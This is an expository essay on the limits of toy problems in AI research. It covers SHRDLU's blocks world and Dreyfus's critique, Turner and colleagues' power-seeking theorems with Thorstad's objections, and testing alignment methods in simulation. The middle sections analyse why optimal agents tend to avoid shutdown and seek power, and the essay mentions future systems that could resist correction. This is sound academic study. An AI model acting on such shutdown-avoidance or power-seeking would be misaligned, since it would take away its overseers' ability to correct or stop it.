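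SHRDLU used information about the objects on the table to interpret sentences. The instruction "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" could mean that the pyramid already on the block should go into the box, or that the pyramid should go onto the block already in the box. Both readings are grammatical, but SHRDLU could choose between them by checking where the pyramid and the block were. It could also clear obstacles and, when asked why it had moved something, explain which goal the move had served.

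A small artificial domain like this is called a **micro-world**. Minsky and Papert, who led AI research at MIT, admitted that almost any statement about a micro-world would be false of the real world, but they hoped to build many micro-worlds and gradually extend and combine them. They had some reason for optimism, because rules had already worked where people expected them to fail. Their *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report* discusses a puzzle from intelligence tests in which a person chooses the figure that completes an analogy. Many people find it hard to imagine a program solving this puzzle because they feel it takes an intuitive grasp of shapes.

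The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected that everyday understanding is not a sum of closed domains. He argued that specialised domains such as business or the theatre are elaborations of a shared everyday world and make sense only to someone who already lives in it. For example, a user could tell SHRDLU that they owned all the blocks that weren't red, and it would then answer questions about which blocks they owned, but ownership in SHRDLU was only a label. A person who understands ownership also knows about gifts, loans, theft and promises, each of which leads to further domains. Adding more shapes and colours to the table doesn't bring a program any closer to this understanding.

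On this view, the micro-world left out the problem of working out what is relevant. Winograd had decided beforehand which facts about the blocks could matter. In an ordinary conversation, almost any fact could matter but very few do, and a program that has only dealt with a closed world has never had to find those few.

Researchers hoped to combine micro-worlds. Suppose that ten micro-worlds have 20 concepts each. If they are independent, joining them takes little work. If any concept may affect any concept in another world, there are 45 pairs of worlds and 18,000 pairs of concepts to check. Researchers could have got an early indication of the difficulty by joining just two worlds and counting how many of the old rules needed rewriting. Winograd himself later became a critic of the approach.

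Large language models can now discuss ownership, loans and blocks, which is strong evidence against the claim that a digital computer could never handle everyday language in general. They fit Dreyfus's narrower objection quite well, since they learned from text about all these subjects together and nobody assembled them from closed domains. But their success doesn't prove that combining closed domains could never have worked. It also doesn't settle whether the models understand ownership in Dreyfus's sense, which involves having a body, practical skills and something at stake.

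### The power-seeking theorems

A more recent case concerns the worry that capable AI systems will seek power whatever their goals, because power is useful for most goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) expresses this worry mathematically using **Markov decision processes**, a standard model in reinforcement learning. The environment has a finite number of states, and the next state depends on the agent's action in the current state and sometimes also on chance. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, and an **optimal policy** collects as much reward as possible.

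Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to achieve different goals from there:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big]$$

Here V* is the total reward that an optimal policy collects starting from s under the reward function R, averaged over many reward functions. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. If the agent can either stay in a state or move to one other state and remain there, the first state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such random numbers.

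The theorems are about what is optimal for "most" reward functions. Turner and colleagues define "most" by taking a reward function and assigning its values to the states in every possible order. Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown or carry on and settle permanently in state A or state B, and only the long-run average reward matters. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to the three final states, and shutdown is optimal only in the two where it gets the 3. If there are 99 other states to settle in and all the rewards differ, shutdown is optimal in 1% of the arrangements.

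In general, if one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of a second, separate set, at least as many arrangements favour the first set as favour the second. The proof also requires that the two sets share no states with the other outcomes worth choosing. Turner and colleagues apply their results to Pac-Man. When a ghost catches the player, the game ends on a fixed screen, whereas staying alive leaves thousands of possible outcomes. Optimal policies therefore tend to avoid being caught, even though most of the reward functions do not resemble the game's score.

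However, an action that leads to a state with more power can still be unlikely to be optimal. In one small environment, going north leads to a state with a power of 3/4, and going north-east leads to one with a power of 2/3. But going north is optimal with a probability of only one third, because it is usually a detour.

### Optimal policies and trained systems

Turner and colleagues stated clearly that their theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely, and they noted that learned policies are rarely optimal. They still expected the main conclusions to generalise, which critics on alignment forums disputed.

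An optimal policy for anything like the real world would require unlimited computation. The critics therefore denied that it is a slight idealisation of a trained system, in the way that a frictionless slope is of a real one. An optimal policy specifies the best action in every situation, whereas a trained network has whatever behaviour the small corrections of training produced. A network that starts from random parameters and trains on a random reward function might soon get stuck in mediocre behaviour and never plan.

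Turner at first defended the theorems as a way to solve a simpler problem before the realistic one. Turner argued that an agent doesn't have to be perfect to see that most goals are easier to achieve without being shut down. Turner later agreed with the critics that optimal policies were the wrong thing to study, and called not listening to them a serious error. Turner also came to think that the paper wrongly treats reward as what a trained agent aims for. Reward determines which behaviour training strengthens, and the resulting agent may pursue something else or have no overall goal.

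Turner continued the mathematical work in a sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, which drops the assumption of optimality and covers procedures that range from optimal to random choice. It requires only that the procedure be retargetable, roughly meaning that changing a setting such as the reward function can redirect it towards other outcomes. Suppose there are ten final outcomes, one of which is shutdown, and an agent picks two at random and takes the one with the higher reward. Averaged over all arrangements of the rewards, it ends in shutdown one time in ten, just as an optimal agent does. This result comes from the number of outcomes and from giving every arrangement equal weight, so it doesn't depend on optimality.

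Thorstad (2024) objects to this equal weighting in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. Developers choose what to reward, so counting all possible reward functions shows at most that they need to use some judgement. This is a fair limit on what the theorems establish. In the example with 100 outcomes, a developer who wants the agent to accept shutdown has to find one of the 1% of arrangements that favour it. That is easy if the developer can specify the agent's goal directly, but hard if training may produce a different goal. Turner and colleagues recognised that designers try to choose good reward functions and may fail, but their theorems cannot give the probability of failure.

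Thorstad also points out that avoiding shutdown is far less extreme than taking over the world. He gives the example that he has many uses for money but would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe has to show that AI systems would pursue power even if doing so would permanently disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that they had no formal account of when seeking power disempowers others.

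A small experiment could have helped test whether findings about optimal agents apply to trained ones. Researchers could train ordinary networks in a simple environment, once for each arrangement of the rewards, and count how often they avoid shutdown. If the trained networks avoided it much less often than the optimal policies, the findings would fail to generalise to trained networks even in a simple environment. If they avoided it about as often, researchers could then make the environment larger or hide part of it from the agent.

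### The obstacle argument

Some writers on alignment forums conclude from cases like these that a toy problem may leave out what makes the real problem hard, so that solving any number of toy problems would not help solve the real one. They borrow the idea of an obstruction from mathematics, where it means a known reason why a whole class of methods cannot prove a result. Mathematicians check early whether a new approach gets past the known obstructions. The writers complain that alignment researchers often work on methods that almost certainly can't get past the central obstructions to alignment.

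A mind may be especially hard to study in pieces. Suppose that several parts of a system can each veto an action or modify the system. A model with only one of these parts may behave completely differently from the whole system, and the results from several such models cannot simply be added together. Leaving out a part can also make a problem look harder than it is, because a theorist may build a complicated explanation for something that would follow easily from the missing part. For example, a perceptron with one layer cannot compute exclusive-or, but adding a second layer makes the problem trivial. Simplification can also make a problem look easier than it is, as the blocks world did for language understanding.

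The usual reply is that toy problems are valuable because they isolate one difficulty at a time. A method may succeed in a full-scale model for many reasons, so its success is weak evidence for the idea behind it. Small experiments also need few resources, so more people can try immature ideas, and researchers can discard the solutions that fail at a larger scale.

The strength of this reply depends on whether anyone can run the larger test. A method for interpreting networks can fail on a language model without much harm, and researchers then know to drop it. If the target is a future AI system that could resist correction, the first full test may come too late, so researchers need a reason in advance to think the toy problem contains the main difficulty.

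By studying a sorting program on short lists, a programmer can understand why it will sort a list of any length, because it repeats the same steps. Igor Aleksander and Helen Morton, quoted by Olazaran, say that a sorting program would be of little use if someone had to rewrite it for lists of different lengths. A perceptron that detects whether a figure is connected has this defect, because its tests must depend on more points as the picture grows. Researchers can look for the same warning sign in other toy solutions by solving the problem at several sizes and checking which parts have to change.

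### Testing a training procedure or a trained model

For alignment, it also matters whether researchers use a toy environment to test a *training procedure* or a *trained model*. In the first case, they run the procedure in many simulated worlds, check that the resulting agents behave well, and then run it from the beginning in the real world. In the second, they train a model in a simulated world and then use that same model in the real one.

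Testing a trained model in a simulation may not show how it will behave in the real world, because good behaviour may mean different things in each. An agent that has learned to help the inhabitants of a simulation has not necessarily learned to help people. Testing the training procedure instead avoids this problem, since the real-world agent learns from real people. But a procedure could produce well-behaved agents in every simulation and badly behaved ones outside, if its success depends on something that all the simulations share but the real world lacks.

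More runs do not remove this risk. If a procedure fails 1% of the time in a given set of simulated worlds, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent runs is about 5%. So 300 runs without a failure are good evidence that the failure rate in those worlds is below 1%, but they do not establish that limit for a world unlike them.

Some researchers want to make the simulated worlds more varied than the real one, so that reality falls within the range they have tested. Others doubt that any simulation can stand in for real people and put more hope in a theory of why the procedure works. The two approaches can support each other, because researchers can use a theory to choose which features of the simulated worlds to vary, and if the procedure fails in any of those worlds, the theory is wrong or incomplete.
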